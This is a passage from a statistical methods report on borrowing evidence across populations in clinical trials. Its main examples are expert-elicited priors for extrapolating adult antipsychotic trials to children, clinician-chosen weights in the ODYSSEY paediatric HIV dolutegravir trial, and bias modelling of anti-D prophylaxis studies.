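### A model in two stages

In the first stage, the analyst combines the adult trials and moves the result to the young. In the second, the moved result becomes the prior for a network meta-analysis of the 19 trials in children and adolescents. The first stage has three parts:

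- **Observed scores.** The mean score y in each arm of an adult trial follows a normal distribution around the true mean θ, with variance sd²/w. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, so it inflates the sampling variance.
- **Effect in each trial.** The true effect δ is the difference between the θs of two arms, divided by the pooled standard deviation.
- **Average effect.** The trial effects δ vary around μ − β with heterogeneity variance τ². Here μ is the average effect in adults, and β is the effect in adults minus the effect in the young.

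A shift of +0.10 is therefore a β of −0.10.

The second-stage prior is centred on the extrapolated mean, μ* = μ − β. Its variance includes τ², so the prior is about as wide as the range of true effects across adult trials. This downweights the adult evidence somewhat even when w is 1, but τ reflects only the variation among adult trials.

### The analysts chose the weights

The psychiatrists had no say in w. Evrenoglou and colleagues gave it a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and suggested three versions:

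| Prior for w | Intended downweighting | Mean | 95% range | Sampling variance at the mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,3) | moderate | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 2 times as large |
| Beta(1,6) | serious | 0.14 | 0.004 to 0.46 | 7 times as large |
| Beta(6,1) | mild | 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.996 | 1.2 times as large |

Evrenoglou and colleagues used only the Beta(3,3) distribution for downweighting, and applied it only to some of the adult trials. In one analysis they downweighted no trials, in another the 16 trials with a high risk of bias, and in a third the 107 trials that included a drug never tested in children and adolescents. They say in their 2023 preprint that they chose these settings mostly to demonstrate the method.

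None of the settings accounts for how far children might differ from adults. A trial with a high risk of bias gives unreliable evidence about adults too, and a well-run adult trial keeps its full weight even if its relevance to a 13-year-old is doubtful. A weight on the sampling variance also loses its effect as adult trials accumulate, for the same reason that a fixed exponent does. In this model, only the uncertainty in β can represent doubt about the difference between the populations.

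### What the psychiatrists saw

The questionnaire listed the 14 drugs and placebo with the average change in adults on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), where a fall means improvement. The figures ran from −27.8 points for clozapine to −14.8 for fluphenazine and trifluoperazine, with −10 for placebo. For each treatment, psychiatrists wrote the change they expected in children and adolescents, with a standard deviation, and ticked a box from "much better" to "much worse". They could skip drugs they did not know. They were also asked for their overall confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, the reasons why effectiveness might differ, and their experience with adult and child patients.

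Evrenoglou and colleagues combined the answers with a meta-analysis model that gives more weight to confident experts. They then subtracted the placebo answer from each drug's answer, because the questionnaire asks about improvement on a treatment and the model uses the advantage over placebo. Improvement on a drug can be larger in the young than in adults even when the advantage over placebo is smaller. For example, adults improve by 19.4 points on haloperidol and 10 on placebo, an advantage of 9.4. A psychiatrist who expects 22 points on haloperidol in the young would tick "a bit better". If the same psychiatrist expects 14 points on placebo, the expected advantage is only 8, so haloperidol would work less well in the young than in adults.

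The questionnaire does not specify whether the requested standard deviation is the psychiatrist's uncertainty about the average change or the variation between individual patients. Its worked example, for a fictional drug, gives a change of −29 with a standard deviation of 10. In adults, an advantage of 9.4 points corresponds to a standardised difference of about −0.45, so the standard deviation between patients is roughly 21 points. If a psychiatrist copied the 10 for both haloperidol and placebo, and the two errors were independent, the difference between the drug and placebo would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, or 0.7 on the standardised scale, which is larger than the effect itself.

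Two of the psychiatrists were co-authors of the study, and at least one had co-written the 2018 network meta-analysis of antipsychotics in children and adolescents that the questionnaire cites. Anyone who knew those results could have let them influence the prior, and the second stage would then count them again.

### The case for and against showing the adult figure

An advantage of showing experts the adult result is that they then judge the shift from the same number the model uses. The shift is a difference from the adult effect, so an expert who misremembers that effect will misstate the shift, even with a perfect understanding of young patients.

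The drawback is that experts may anchor on the adult figures, and the layout may have increased that risk. The table listed the adult improvements from largest to smallest, which encourages experts to give answers in the same order, and the fictional example shifted the adult figure by only three points.

The published results cannot show how strong the anchoring was, because every psychiatrist saw the same table. The analysts could have withheld the adult figures from half of the 22 willing experts and compared the answers. Another option is to ask each expert for a direction and a reason before showing the adult figure and asking for a number.

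### Results

Evrenoglou and colleagues fitted six models with informative priors, combining each of the three weighting schemes with either the experts' shifts or shifts estimated from the trials. The table shows the effects of six of the drugs against placebo, as reported in the preprint's appendix. The two columns with shifts come from the models without downweighting.

| Drug | Young patients' trials alone | All trials pooled | Shift from data | Shift from experts |
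|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole | −0.43 (−0.72 to −0.14) | −0.43 (−0.51 to −0.35) | −0.43 (−0.63 to −0.22) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.26) |
| Clozapine | −1.06 (−1.73 to −0.35) | −0.87 (−1.05 to −0.70) | −0.87 (−1.17 to −0.58) | −0.77 (−1.07 to −0.47) |
| Haloperidol | −0.24 (−0.89 to +0.44) | −0.45 (−0.51 to −0.39) | −0.46 (−0.67 to −0.25) | −0.30 (−0.54 to −0.06) |
| Ziprasidone | −0.15 (−0.54 to +0.23) | −0.36 (−0.45 to −0.27) | −0.39 (−0.74 to −0.04) | −0.17 (−0.39 to +0.06) |
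| Loxapine | −0.14 (−1.03 to +0.83) | −0.32 (−0.52 to −0.11) | −0.40 (−0.71 to −0.09) | −0.06 (−0.38 to +0.26) |
| Fluphenazine | +1.12 (+0.12 to +2.15) | +0.01 (−0.30 to +0.31) | +0.06 (−0.32 to +0.44) | +0.36 (−0.05 to +0.79) |

Borrowing made most estimates much more precise. No trial in children and adolescents had compared haloperidol with placebo. With the experts' shifts, haloperidol's interval shrank to about a third of its former width and excluded zero. Clozapine ranked first in every model.

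Evrenoglou and colleagues found only small differences among the six models and suggest that the large amount of adult data explains this. They name loxapine as the only drug whose comparison with placebo led to different conclusions. It helps young patients under the data-based shift but may have no effect under the experts' shift. Ziprasidone should be included by the same standard, because its interval excludes zero in all three data-based models and includes zero in all three expert models.

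The estimate for clozapine also varied among the expert models, from −0.77 without downweighting to −1.07 with either downweighting scheme. It is odd that downweighting 16 trials and downweighting a different set of 107 changed the estimate by the same amount, especially as the three data-based models all gave about −0.88.

The experts' shifts made the largest difference for older drugs. Haloperidol, loxapine, fluphenazine and trifluoperazine look less effective than in the data-based models, while the estimates for aripiprazole, olanzapine and lurasidone hardly change. The estimate for molindone, another old drug, does not change at all. The psychiatrists may know something about the older drugs that the trials did not show. They may also have had little experience to draw on, since few of them are likely to have treated many children with trifluoperazine. Evrenoglou and colleagues suggest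 that new trials should give priority to the comparisons where the experts' judgements differ from the data.

Some of the psychiatrists said they found it difficult to suggest a value. The difficulty may come from the method as well as the subject, because a psychiatrist filling in a form alone cannot ask what a question means or see what an answer implies.

### A check on the printed model

In the first stage as printed, the adult trials provide information about μ − β but not about μ and β separately, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse that stage. An adult effect of −0.50 with β = 0 fits the trials exactly as well as an adult effect of −0.60 with β = −0.10, since both give μ − β = −0.50.

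Write L(μ − β) for the likelihood of the adult data and p(β) for the prior on β. If the prior on μ is flat, the joint posterior is

p(μ, β | adult data) ∝ L(μ − β) × p(β).

Now replace μ with the extrapolated mean μ* = μ − β. For any given β this only slides the scale along, so no extra factor appears:

p(μ*, β | adult data) ∝ L(μ*) × p(β).

The right-hand side is a product of one term in μ* and one in β, so the two are independent. Integrating over β leaves

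**p(μ* | adult data) ∝ L(μ*).**

The extrapolated mean therefore follows the adult data whatever prior the experts supply for β. The model wrongly applies their shift to its estimate of the adult effect, which becomes μ* + β.

In the worked example from the start of this report, the adult trials gave −0.50 (0.10) and the expert's shift was +0.10 (0.15), so β is −0.10 (0.15). The prior for children should be −0.40 (0.18). Leaving aside variation between trials, the printed model would leave both the expert's shift and its uncertainty out of the prior for children, giving −0.50 (0.10), the same as full pooling. It would also put the adult effect at −0.60 (0.18), although the adult trials found −0.50.

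Using a nearly flat prior on μ instead of a flat one makes little difference. Evrenoglou and colleagues describe a normal distribution with variance 10,000 as the usual choice for such effects. With that prior, the extrapolated mean in the worked example would move by about a millionth of the shift.

Their results do not fit this prediction. Under the printed equations with a flat prior, the expert shifts and the data-based shifts should give the same estimates apart from simulation error, but loxapine was estimated at −0.06 with one and −0.40 with the other. The analysis they ran must therefore have differed from that setup in some way. An informative prior on the adult effects, for instance, would constrain μ, so β could shift the extrapolated mean. The algebra does not show that the published estimates are wrong. Evrenoglou and colleagues have released their R code and data, and an analyst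 should check in the code how β enters the model before adopting the method.

### Applying the shift outside the likelihood

The problem goes away if β never enters the model for the adult trials:

1. **Analyse the adult trials alone.** This gives a posterior for μ with mean m and variance V.
2. **Apply the shift afterwards.** Draw β from its prior, which has mean b and variance s², and subtract it from a draw of μ. The results have mean m − b and variance V + s².
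3. **Use that distribution as the prior for the young**, adding τ² if the analyst wants to allow for variation between trials as well.

In the worked example this gives −0.40 (0.18), as it should. A quick way to test any existing program is to set β to an absurd value, such as 5, and rerun the first stage. If the extrapolated mean does not change, the program is not applying the shift to the prior.

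In a network, the shifts for different drugs need a joint distribution. Each shift against placebo uses the same placebo answer, so an error in that answer moves all the shifts together. If the experts are equally unsure about every treatment and their errors are independent, the shifts for any two drugs have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose each shift has a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference between two drugs' shifts then also has a standard deviation of 0.20, but it would be 0.28 if an analyst entered the priors as independent. Comparisons between drugs, the main reason for a network meta-analysis, would then look less certain than the experts believe.

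### Estimating the shift from the trials

The data-based alternative needs no experts. For each pair of treatments, the analyst estimates the effect separately in adults and in the young, and centres the prior for β on the difference, d. Most pairs have only one trial in the young, so Evrenoglou and colleagues assume that true effects vary between trials by the same amount in both populations.

This is the method that uses the target data twice. If the analyst applies the shift outside the likelihood, the centre of the prior for the young is the adult estimate minus d, or

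adult − (adult − young) = young.

The adult estimate cancels, which leaves the prior centred on the very result that the analyst is about to combine with it.

Where no trial in the young has compared two treatments, the difference between populations cannot be calculated, so Evrenoglou and colleagues use a vague prior for β with variance 10,000. A shift that uncertain should prevent almost all borrowing. But no trial in the young compared haloperidol with placebo, and the data-based model still gave −0.46 with a narrow interval, centred almost where full pooling put it. The printed equations would produce this result if β had no effect. The loxapine result suggests that β did have an effect, which is one more reason to check the code.

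One way to avoid the double use is to estimate the shift for one drug from the others. The preprint's appendix gives direct comparisons with placebo for five drugs:

| Drug | Young patients' trials | All trials pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| Olanzapine | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Paliperidone | −0.44 | −0.52 | +0.08 |
| Quetiapine | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
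| Risperidone | −0.80 | −0.44 | −0.36 |

The pooled figures include the young patients' trials, but adult trials dominate them. The average difference is −0.09, with a standard error of about 0.11, so these drugs work at least roughly as well in the young as in adults. An analyst could use this average as the shift for haloperidol, with extra uncertainty because drugs differ. Someone would still have to judge whether haloperidol, an older drug, should behave like these five, and the psychiatrists' answers suggest they would have said no.

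### Eliciting differences along an exposure-response curve

An exposure-response curve shows how the probability of responding to a drug rises with the amount of drug in the body. In *A Novel Bayesian Extrapolation Design for Assessing Equivalence in Exposure-Response Curves*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2025) ask the expert for the difference between the children's curve and the adult curve at three chosen exposures, instead of one shift for the whole treatment. This suits a pharmacologist who expects children to respond less than adults at low concentrations but equally well at high ones.

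The expert can state a mean and variance for each difference, or a median and quartiles as in the Sheffield framework. The analyst turns the answers into a prior for the intercept and slope of the children's curve, and mixes it with a very vague prior. Here w is the mixture weight on the informative part. The differences are added to an adult curve that has already been fitted, so the fit to the adult data cannot change to offset them.

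Cai and colleagues illustrate the design with darunavir, an HIV drug, but they assumed the differences instead of asking experts. They set each one at 5 per cent of the adult log odds, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They also reconstructed the children's curve from published results, which makes a comparison possible:

| Exposure (log scale) | Adults responding | Assumed difference in log odds | Difference on the reconstructed curve |
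|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| 3.125 | 83% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 4.375 | 97% | +0.17 | +0.62 |

The reconstructed curve is rough because it passes through two points that they chose from a graph. Even so, a standard deviation of 0.01 implies near certainty that the odds lie within about 2 per cent of the assumed value, and the differences at the lowest and highest exposures are far outside that range. A careful elicitation would be unlikely to produce such a small standard deviation.

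The design's main safeguard is a small w. The curves count as similar if the children's response rate is very probably less than 20 percentage points below the adults' throughout the range of interest. In simulations with 45 children, raising w from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the chance of wrongly declaring similarity from 16.5 to 43.5 per cent, and the chance of correctly declaring it from 70.5 to 83.5 per cent. Cai and colleagues favour w = 0.1 with 50 children, which gave more stable results.

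Their method of building the prior also needs a correction before it is used with real experts. They simulate 1,000 differences at each of the three exposures from the expert's distributions, then fit a single curve to all 3,000. Simulating more differences makes the fit more precise, so the prior narrows as the simulation grows. An expert's standard deviation of 0.15 would shrink to roughly 0.15/√1,000, or 0.005. The analyst can instead draw one difference at each exposure, fit a curve to those three points, and repeat. The spread of the fitted curves then reflects the expert's uncertainty.

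The analyst also has to decide how the three differences are related. An expert who is too optimistic about children at one concentration will probably be too optimistic at the next, and drawing the differences independently would let these errors partly cancel. Few clinicians think in log odds, so it would be easier to tell them that 67 in 100 adults respond at a given concentration and ask how many children would, although they would again see the adult figure before answering.

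## Asking how much the source data should count: HIV treatment in young children

In the antipsychotic study, psychiatrists supplied the shift and analysts chose the downweighting. In the ODYSSEY trial of HIV treatment, thirteen clinicians instead decided how much weight the data from older children should have in an analysis of younger ones, and the analysts fixed the shift at zero. Turner, Turkova and colleagues describe the method in *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*. The trial's results, which came out later, show how much difference the clinicians' choice made.

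### The two groups of children

ODYSSEY compared treatment based on dolutegravir, an antiretroviral drug, with the standard treatments of the time. The main outcome was treatment failure within 96 weeks, meaning that the virus was not under control or the child became seriously ill from HIV or died. The investigators aimed to show that dolutegravir was non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard treatment by more than an agreed margin. This required the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval for the difference in failure rates (dolutegravir minus standard treatment) to be below 10 percentage points.

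The main trial enrolled 707 children who weighed at least 14 kg, nearly all aged six or over. Another 85 children under 14 kg, most younger than three, joined once a suitable tablet was available. The older children are the source population and the younger children are the target. Both groups were in the same trial and had the same definition of failure, so the clinicians could concentrate on how age might change the effect.

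There were good reasons to think the effect of dolutegravir might differ in younger children. Small children depend on carers to give them their medicine, and their bodies handle drugs differently. The comparison treatment also differed. Among older children starting their first treatment with standard care, 92 per cent took efavirenz, according to *Dolutegravir as First- or Second-Line Treatment for HIV-1 Infection in Children* (Turkova, White and colleagues, 2021). In the younger group, 74 per cent of those on standard care took a protease inhibitor, a different class of drug, according to *Once-daily dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy in infants and children living with HIV* (Amuge, Lugemwa and colleagues, 2022).

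### Three ways of asking

Turner and colleagues first tried four methods on five of their co-authors. They dropped the one that asked for an estimate and an interquartile range, because it was hard to explain. They kept the other three because people found it helpful to answer the same question in several ways and then reconsider.

The 13 clinicians all treated children with HIV, and 11 of them were ODYSSEY investigators. Turner interviewed 12 in person and one by telephone in May 2019, before anyone knew the older children's results, so the clinicians could not count those results twice.

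In the first stage, each clinician imagined a trial in older children so large that its result was practically the true effect. In this trial, treatment failed in 18 per cent of children on standard care, and dolutegravir lowered the failure rate by 5 percentage points. The clinician then said what true difference in younger children would be surprising, first in dolutegravir's favour and then against it. To show how likely the true difference was to lie between these two values, the clinician divided 100 counters between the inside and the outside of the range.

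The imaginary trial is a good way to separate the kinds of spread that experts tend to confuse. The older children's result has no sampling error, and the question is about the true difference in younger children, so the clinicians' range can only reflect their doubt about how the two groups differ. They also gave this range without first giving a best guess, which guarded against anchoring.

The second stage repeated the question, but with 18 per cent failing in both arms of the imaginary trial. Clinicians found this harder because they could not easily believe that the drugs would perform equally well, but their answers help to distinguish an additive shift from a proportional one. The median expectation for younger children was −6 points when dolutegravir's effect in older children was −5, and −2 when it was zero. A proportional shift would have made the second answer zero, so the clinicians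 were thinking of something closer to a fixed extra benefit of 1 or 2 points.

In the third stage, the clinicians chose a weight directly. They learned that the older children's data would get about 90 per cent of the weight if every child counted equally, and none if the analysis ignored those data. A spreadsheet showed the range of effects each weight implied, which the clinicians could compare with their earlier answers before deciding. The analysis used this weight instead of the ranges. One clinician was more confident in the first-stage range, so Turner and colleagues converted that range into a weight.

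A direct question about weight has two weaknesses. The figure of 90 per cent may have acted as an anchor. Investigators who hope for a clear result can also see that a higher weight makes it more likely, which is less obvious to them when they give a range. The spreadsheet offers some protection, because it shows the clinician what a high weight implies about the two groups.

### From a range to a weight

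Suppose a clinician gives a range from a to b and a probability p that it contains the truth. If the clinician's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its mean and standard deviation are

**mean = (a + b)/2**

**σδ = (b − a)/(2z), where z = Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, so z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent range and 1.64 for a 90 per cent range. σδ is the between-population standard deviation.

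The model is a commensurate prior centred on the older children's result. Let σ₀ be the standard error of the effect in older children and σ₁ the standard error in younger children. The weight on the older children's data is then

**W = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₀² + σδ²)**

Turner and colleagues illustrate the analysis with invented results. The 95 per cent intervals run from −8 to 4 points in older children and from −10 to 24 points in younger children. Dividing the widths of these intervals by 3.92 gives standard errors of 3.06 and 8.67 points.

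If a clinician is 90 per cent sure that the effect in younger children lies between −12 and 0, the mean is −6 and σδ is 12/(2 × 1.645), or 3.65. The weight is then 75.2/(75.2 + 9.4 + 13.3), or 77 per cent.

The spreadsheet also has to work backwards, from a weight to a range:

σδ² = σ₁²(1 − W)/W − σ₀²

A weight of 78 per cent gives a σδ of 3.4 points. If the effect in older children were −5, the 95 per cent range for younger children would run from about −12 to 2.

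The weight depends on the size of the target group as well as on the clinicians' opinion. With the same σδ of 3.4 but a standard error of 1 point in younger children, the older children's data would get less than 8 per cent of the weight, however many older children there were. In an earlier elicitation, described in *Eliciting and using expert opinions* (2005), experts judged how treatment effects differed between three groups of patients, each with its own trial. The combined estimates were very close to those from the separate trials, perhaps for the same reason.

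### What the clinicians chose

The median weight was 78 per cent, and half of the clinicians chose between 75 and 84 per cent. The analysis used the median so that extreme opinions would not affect it.

Because the 85 younger children carry the other 22 per cent of the weight, the older children count as 85 × 0.78/0.22, or 301 children, which brings the total effective sample size to 386. Turner and colleagues calculated that, if 18 per cent failed in each arm, the combined analysis had an 84 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority, compared with 20 per cent for the younger children alone.

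A new trial in 386 children would have a power of only about 68 per cent by the usual formula, allowing for the same loss to follow-up. The predictive power of 84 per cent is higher probably because the calculation treats a favourable result in older children as already known. Borrowing increases the risk of error if that result does not apply to younger children. Suppose the older children showed no difference between the drugs, but dolutegravir raised the failure rate in younger ones by 10 percentage points. With the standard errors above, the combined analysis would still wrongly show dolutegravir to be non-inferior about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for an analysis of the younger children alone.

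Before the interviews, the investigators wrote a rule into the statistical analysis plan. If at least 80 per cent of the clinicians chose weights within 30 percentage points of one another, the analysis with borrowing would be primary. Otherwise, the primary analysis would use only the younger children's data. All 13 weights fell within a 30-point range, so the analysis with borrowing became primary.

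Because the rule was fixed in advance, nobody could choose the analysis after seeing which gave the better answer. But the rule only tests whether the experts agree, and 13 colleagues can agree and still be wrong. It is also more lenient than it looks, because the amount of data borrowed rises steeply at high weights, from the equivalent of 128 children at a weight of 60 per cent to practically all 707 at 90 per cent.

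The clinicians' weights seem to have covered most of that span. Turner and colleagues repeated their illustration with each clinician's weight. The observed effect in that illustration was −2 points in older children and +7 in younger ones. The estimates for younger children ranged from −1 (−6 to 4) to 2 (−9 to 12), which implies weights from roughly 60 to 90 per cent. The median weight gave an estimate of 0 (−8 to 8), which showed non-inferiority. The most cautious clinician's weight would not have shown it, because the interval extended beyond 10.

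### If the ranges were too narrow

The formula for the weight assumes that the stated probability is accurate. The clinicians' median confidence in their ranges was 90 per cent, but experts' ranges often contain the truth less frequently than the experts think. The table shows what the weight should be for the range of −12 to 2 if such ranges are less reliable than a 95 per cent range.

| How often such ranges contain the truth | σδ, in points | Weight on older children | Older children borrowed |
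|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.6 | 77% | 289 |
| 80% | 5.5 | 66% | 163 |
| 70% | 6.8 | 58% | 116 |
| 60% | 8.3 | 49% | 81 |
| 44% | 12.0 | 33% | 42 |

At 60 per cent, σδ is 7/0.84, or 8.3 points, and the weight should be about 49 per cent. The number of borrowed children then falls by nearly three-quarters. The last row uses the share of neurologists' 95 per cent ranges that contained the results of trials in their own field. Nobody knows which row applies to the ODYSSEY clinicians, who judged a single difference.

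In Turner and colleagues' illustration, a weight of 49 per cent would change the estimate from 0 (−8 to 8) to about 3 (−10 to 15), which would no longer show non-inferiority. An analyst could show experts a table like this one before they choose a weight, or use a lower weight in a second analysis.

Another possible check is to estimate how similar the populations are from earlier studies, as *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* does for trials that look for a safe dose. The paper notes that the choice of studies is subjective and affects the answer, and suggests that medical experts could review and adjust the estimated similarity. For ODYSSEY, the clinicians could have compared their ranges with the differences between older and younger children in earlier HIV trials, but randomised evidence in such small children was scarce.

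### What the trial found

By 96 weeks, treatment had failed in 12 of the 42 younger children on dolutegravir and 21 of the 43 on standard care. Amuge and colleagues report the primary analysis alongside analyses with no borrowing and with full pooling. Turkova and colleagues reported the older children's result.

| Analysis | Weight on older children | Difference in failure rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
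| Older children alone | 100% | −8 (−14 to −3) |
| Younger children alone | 0% | −18 (−36 to 2) |
| Younger children, with borrowing | 78% | −10 (−19 to −2) |
| Full pooling | about 90% | −9 (−14 to −3) |

The estimate with borrowing works out as 0.78 × (−8) + 0.22 × (−18) = −10.2. The older children's interval, which aidsmap reported as −13.5 to −2.6, implies a standard error of 2.8. The younger children's interval implies 9.7. In this model the standard deviation of the combined estimate is √(1 − W) × σ₁, which is √0.22 × 9.7, or 4.5. This gives an interval from −19 to −1, compared with the published −19 to −2. Rounding and small differences in how the trial team calculated its standard errors could account for the gap.

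The published interval reflects uncertainty about whether the two groups are alike. A plain weighted average that allowed only for sampling error would have given an interval of about −16 to −4.

Borrowing reduced the estimated benefit from 18 points to 10 but strengthened the evidence of a benefit, because the interval became less than half as wide. The younger group's data alone had already shown non-inferiority. With borrowing, the interval also excluded zero, which showed superiority. That conclusion depends on the weight given to the source data. At 49 per cent, the estimate would have been −13 with an interval from about −27 to 0, so superiority would have been in doubt. Amuge and colleagues caution that the clinical opinion might not be reliable.

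Fixing the weight instead of σδ also allowed the implied σδ to change once the results were in. The clinicians chose a weight of 78 per cent when the planners expected 18 per cent of children to fail. In the younger group 39 per cent did, which made that group's result less precise than planned. With the actual standard errors, a weight of 78 per cent corresponds to a σδ of 4.3 points, compared with the 3.4 or so that the clinicians had accepted. Keeping σδ at 3.4 would have raised the weight to 83 per cent but left the estimate at −10, so the mismatch made little difference here. It could be larger in another trial, so it is safer to record the experts' judgement as a standard deviation and calculate the weight when the data arrive.

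### Why the shift was zero

The clinicians expected dolutegravir to have a slightly larger benefit in younger children, but the model did not include this expectation. Turner and colleagues wanted to use clinical opinion to set how much the older children's data counted, without directly moving the estimate for the younger ones. If every clinician had moved both ends of their range by the same amount, the analysis would have been the same.

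Using the expected shift would have changed the final estimate little. The estimate moves by the shift multiplied by the weight on the source. The median expectations imply a shift of −1 or −2 points, which would have moved the estimate by −0.8 or −1.6. It would have been −11 or −12 instead of −10, and dolutegravir would still have been superior.

A zero shift seems a sensible precaution because most of the experts were investigators in the trial, and their expected shift favoured the new drug. But three of them gave specific reasons for it. Carers supervise treatment in small children, whereas adolescents often miss doses, and the standard drugs available for small children are harder to tolerate. An analyst who sets these reasons aside is still judging the prior's location, by assuming that age makes no difference on average.

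If the prior stays centred on zero, its standard deviation should at least be large enough to account for the shift the experts expect. With a typical expected shift of −1.5, σδ would rise from 3.4 to √(3.4² + 1.5²), or 3.7, and the weight would fall from 78 to 76 per cent. The correction is small in ODYSSEY, but it would matter if experts expected a shift as large as their uncertainty.

The choice of scale probably mattered more. A zero shift in percentage points means that dolutegravir prevents the same number of failures per 100 children in both groups. But on standard care, treatment failed more than twice as often in younger children as in older ones, so there were more failures to prevent. Failure rates on dolutegravir and standard care were 14 and 22 per cent in older children, a ratio of 0.64, and 31 and 48 per cent in younger children, a ratio of 0.65, so the drug's relative effect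 was about the same in both groups. Applying the older children's ratio to the younger group's 48 per cent predicts a difference of about −17 points, close to the −18 observed. The analysis pulled the observed difference back to −10 because it borrowed the older children's result as a difference in percentage points.

The close match may be partly luck, since it rests on 33 failures in the younger group. But it is a reason to ask experts how often they expect treatment to fail in the target population under standard care. The first-stage question specified the failure rate only for older children. A clinician who expected treatment to fail in 40 or 50 per cent of infants might have given quite a different range.

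We cannot yet tell whether zero was the right shift. The observed difference in effect between the groups was −10 points, with a standard error of about 10, and Amuge and colleagues found no clear sign that the effects differed (p = 0.32). Turkova and colleagues found no evidence that the effect varied with age or weight among the older children, but that group included hardly any children under six. Mujuru, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dolutegravir as First- or Second-line Treatment for Children With HIV*, followed both groups for longer. By 192 weeks, the estimated failure rates were 26 per cent on dolutegravir and 41 per cent on standard care in the younger group, and 18 and 31 per cent in the older one. The differences are −15 and −13 points, so the gap between the groups had shrunk to 2 points, about what the clinicians had expected. These figures estimate what would have happened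 if no child had changed to the other treatment, so they are not directly comparable with the 96-week results. The younger group also has only 85 children.

### Asking how much studies differ from one another

The ODYSSEY clinicians could ignore differences between trials because all the children were in one trial. When the source evidence comes from many trials, the analyst also needs to know how much true effects vary between trials within a population, which statisticians call between-study heterogeneity. Ren and colleagues reviewed company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on new treatments. Of the 24 submissions that used only a network meta-analysis assuming no heterogeneity, 17 gave insufficient data as the reason. None of them argued that the true effects were the same.

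Ren and colleagues ask about R, the ratio of the largest to the smallest odds ratio that could arise across a set of studies. "Largest" and "smallest" mean the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. On the log scale those two values are 3.92 standard deviations apart, so the heterogeneity standard deviation is

**τ = log(R)/3.92**

The expert first says whether the true effects could be identical in every study. If the expert is certain that they are, τ is zero. If not, the expert gives the largest plausible value of R. An expert who says 10 rules out any τ above 0.59. The expert then spreads chips over the values of R between 1 and that maximum. For example, placing 5 of 20 chips between 2 and 3 gives a 25 per cent probability that τ is between 0.18 and 0.28.

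An expert can stop at any step. If they can give only a maximum, the analyst takes a published distribution of heterogeneity from past meta-analyses and cuts it off at that value. The analyst then shows the expert how much probability the resulting distribution gives to low (below 0.1), moderate (0.1 to 0.5), high (0.5 to 1) and extreme heterogeneity. In a network meta-analysis, the expert answers for the pair of treatments they know best and then says whether the same probabilities seem right for the others.

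The method can replace a vague prior that allows implausibly large differences between studies. Ren and colleagues reanalysed four studies of whether treatments for severe ulcerative colitis prevented surgical removal of the colon. Assuming no heterogeneity, the odds ratio for ciclosporin against placebo was 0.13 (0.03 to 0.44). A vague prior, which treated all values of τ from 0 to 5 as equally likely, gave 0.02 (0 to 1.46). With that prior, there was an 87 per cent probability that the odds ratio in one study would be 50 or more times that in another, which no clinician would believe. An elicited prior gave 0.12 (0.03 to 0.47). The judgements were Ren's own, so the example illustrates the method but does not show what a panel of clinicians would say.

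Using τ as the between-population standard deviation would be a mistake, because τ describes how trials vary within one population. It can lead to too much borrowing when the adult trials are consistent and too little when they vary widely. For example, adult trials may vary widely because hospitals use different doses, even though an expert is confident that children respond like adults on average. If R is 4, τ is 0.35, and using that value for the difference between populations would discard much of the adult evidence for no good reason.

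An interviewer can keep the two quantities apart by using the device from ODYSSEY's first stage and asking the expert to imagine a hundred very large trials in adults and a hundred in children. The distance between the two averages reflects the difference between the populations, and the spread within each hundred is the heterogeneity. Ren and colleagues' question can also be asked about populations if the expert has seen a drug used in many of them. If the expert expects the largest odds ratio to be about twice the smallest, the log odds ratios have a standard deviation of log(2)/3.92, or 0.18, around a common mean. The difference between any two of them then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.18, or 0.25.

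## Asking about each difference in each study: anti-D prophylaxis in pregnancy

The ODYSSEY clinicians gave a single range for everything that might make dolutegravir work differently in younger children. Ten years before those interviews, in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues listed every way in which each source study fell short of the question they wanted to answer, and gave each shortfall its own shift and spread.

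Their example was anti-D immunoglobulin, an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood. If the baby is Rhesus positive, some of its blood can enter the mother's bloodstream and cause her to make antibodies against it. Doctors call this sensitisation. The antibodies can cause severe anaemia, disability or death in a later baby. Since 1969 many countries have offered the injection after the birth. In 2001 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, then under an earlier name) commissioned an evaluation of offering it routinely during pregnancy as well.

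The evaluation found 11 studies, most of them poor. Only one was randomised, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. NICE relied mainly on the two British studies closest to its question, which together gave an odds ratio for sensitisation of 0.37 (0.21 to 0.65). Turner and colleagues object that this treats two studies as perfect and the rest as worthless. They used eight of the 11, leaving out one without a usable control group and two that reused an earlier study's controls.

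### Separating rigour from relevance

A study can have internal bias, a lack of rigour that makes it a poor guide even to its own question, or external bias, a lack of relevance that would remain even if the study had been conducted perfectly. When an adult trial is used as evidence about children, poor blinding in the trial is an internal bias, and the difference between adults and children is an external one.

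The two are easy to confuse, so Turner and colleagues use an imaginary study to separate them. They first define the target question, with its population, treatment, comparison and outcome. For each real study, they then write a short protocol for an idealised version with the same aims but no flaws in its conduct. The table shows both for a Swedish study by Hermann and colleagues from 1984.

| | Target question | Idealised Hermann study |
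|---|---|---|
| Population | Unsensitised pregnant Rhesus negative women in the UK | Unsensitised Rhesus negative women who had Rhesus positive babies at one Swedish hospital |
| Treatment | 500 units at 28 and at 34 weeks | 1,250 units once, at 32–34 weeks |
| Comparison | Anti-D after birth and after events that might cause sensitisation | The same |
| Outcome | Sensitisation that will affect a later pregnancy | Sensitisation eight months after birth |

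Differences between the two columns are external biases, while internal biases are differences between the idealised study and what actually happened. In Hermann's study, for example, the treated women gave birth between 1973 and 1977 but the controls were from 1968 to 1977, and nobody adjusted for other differences between the groups.

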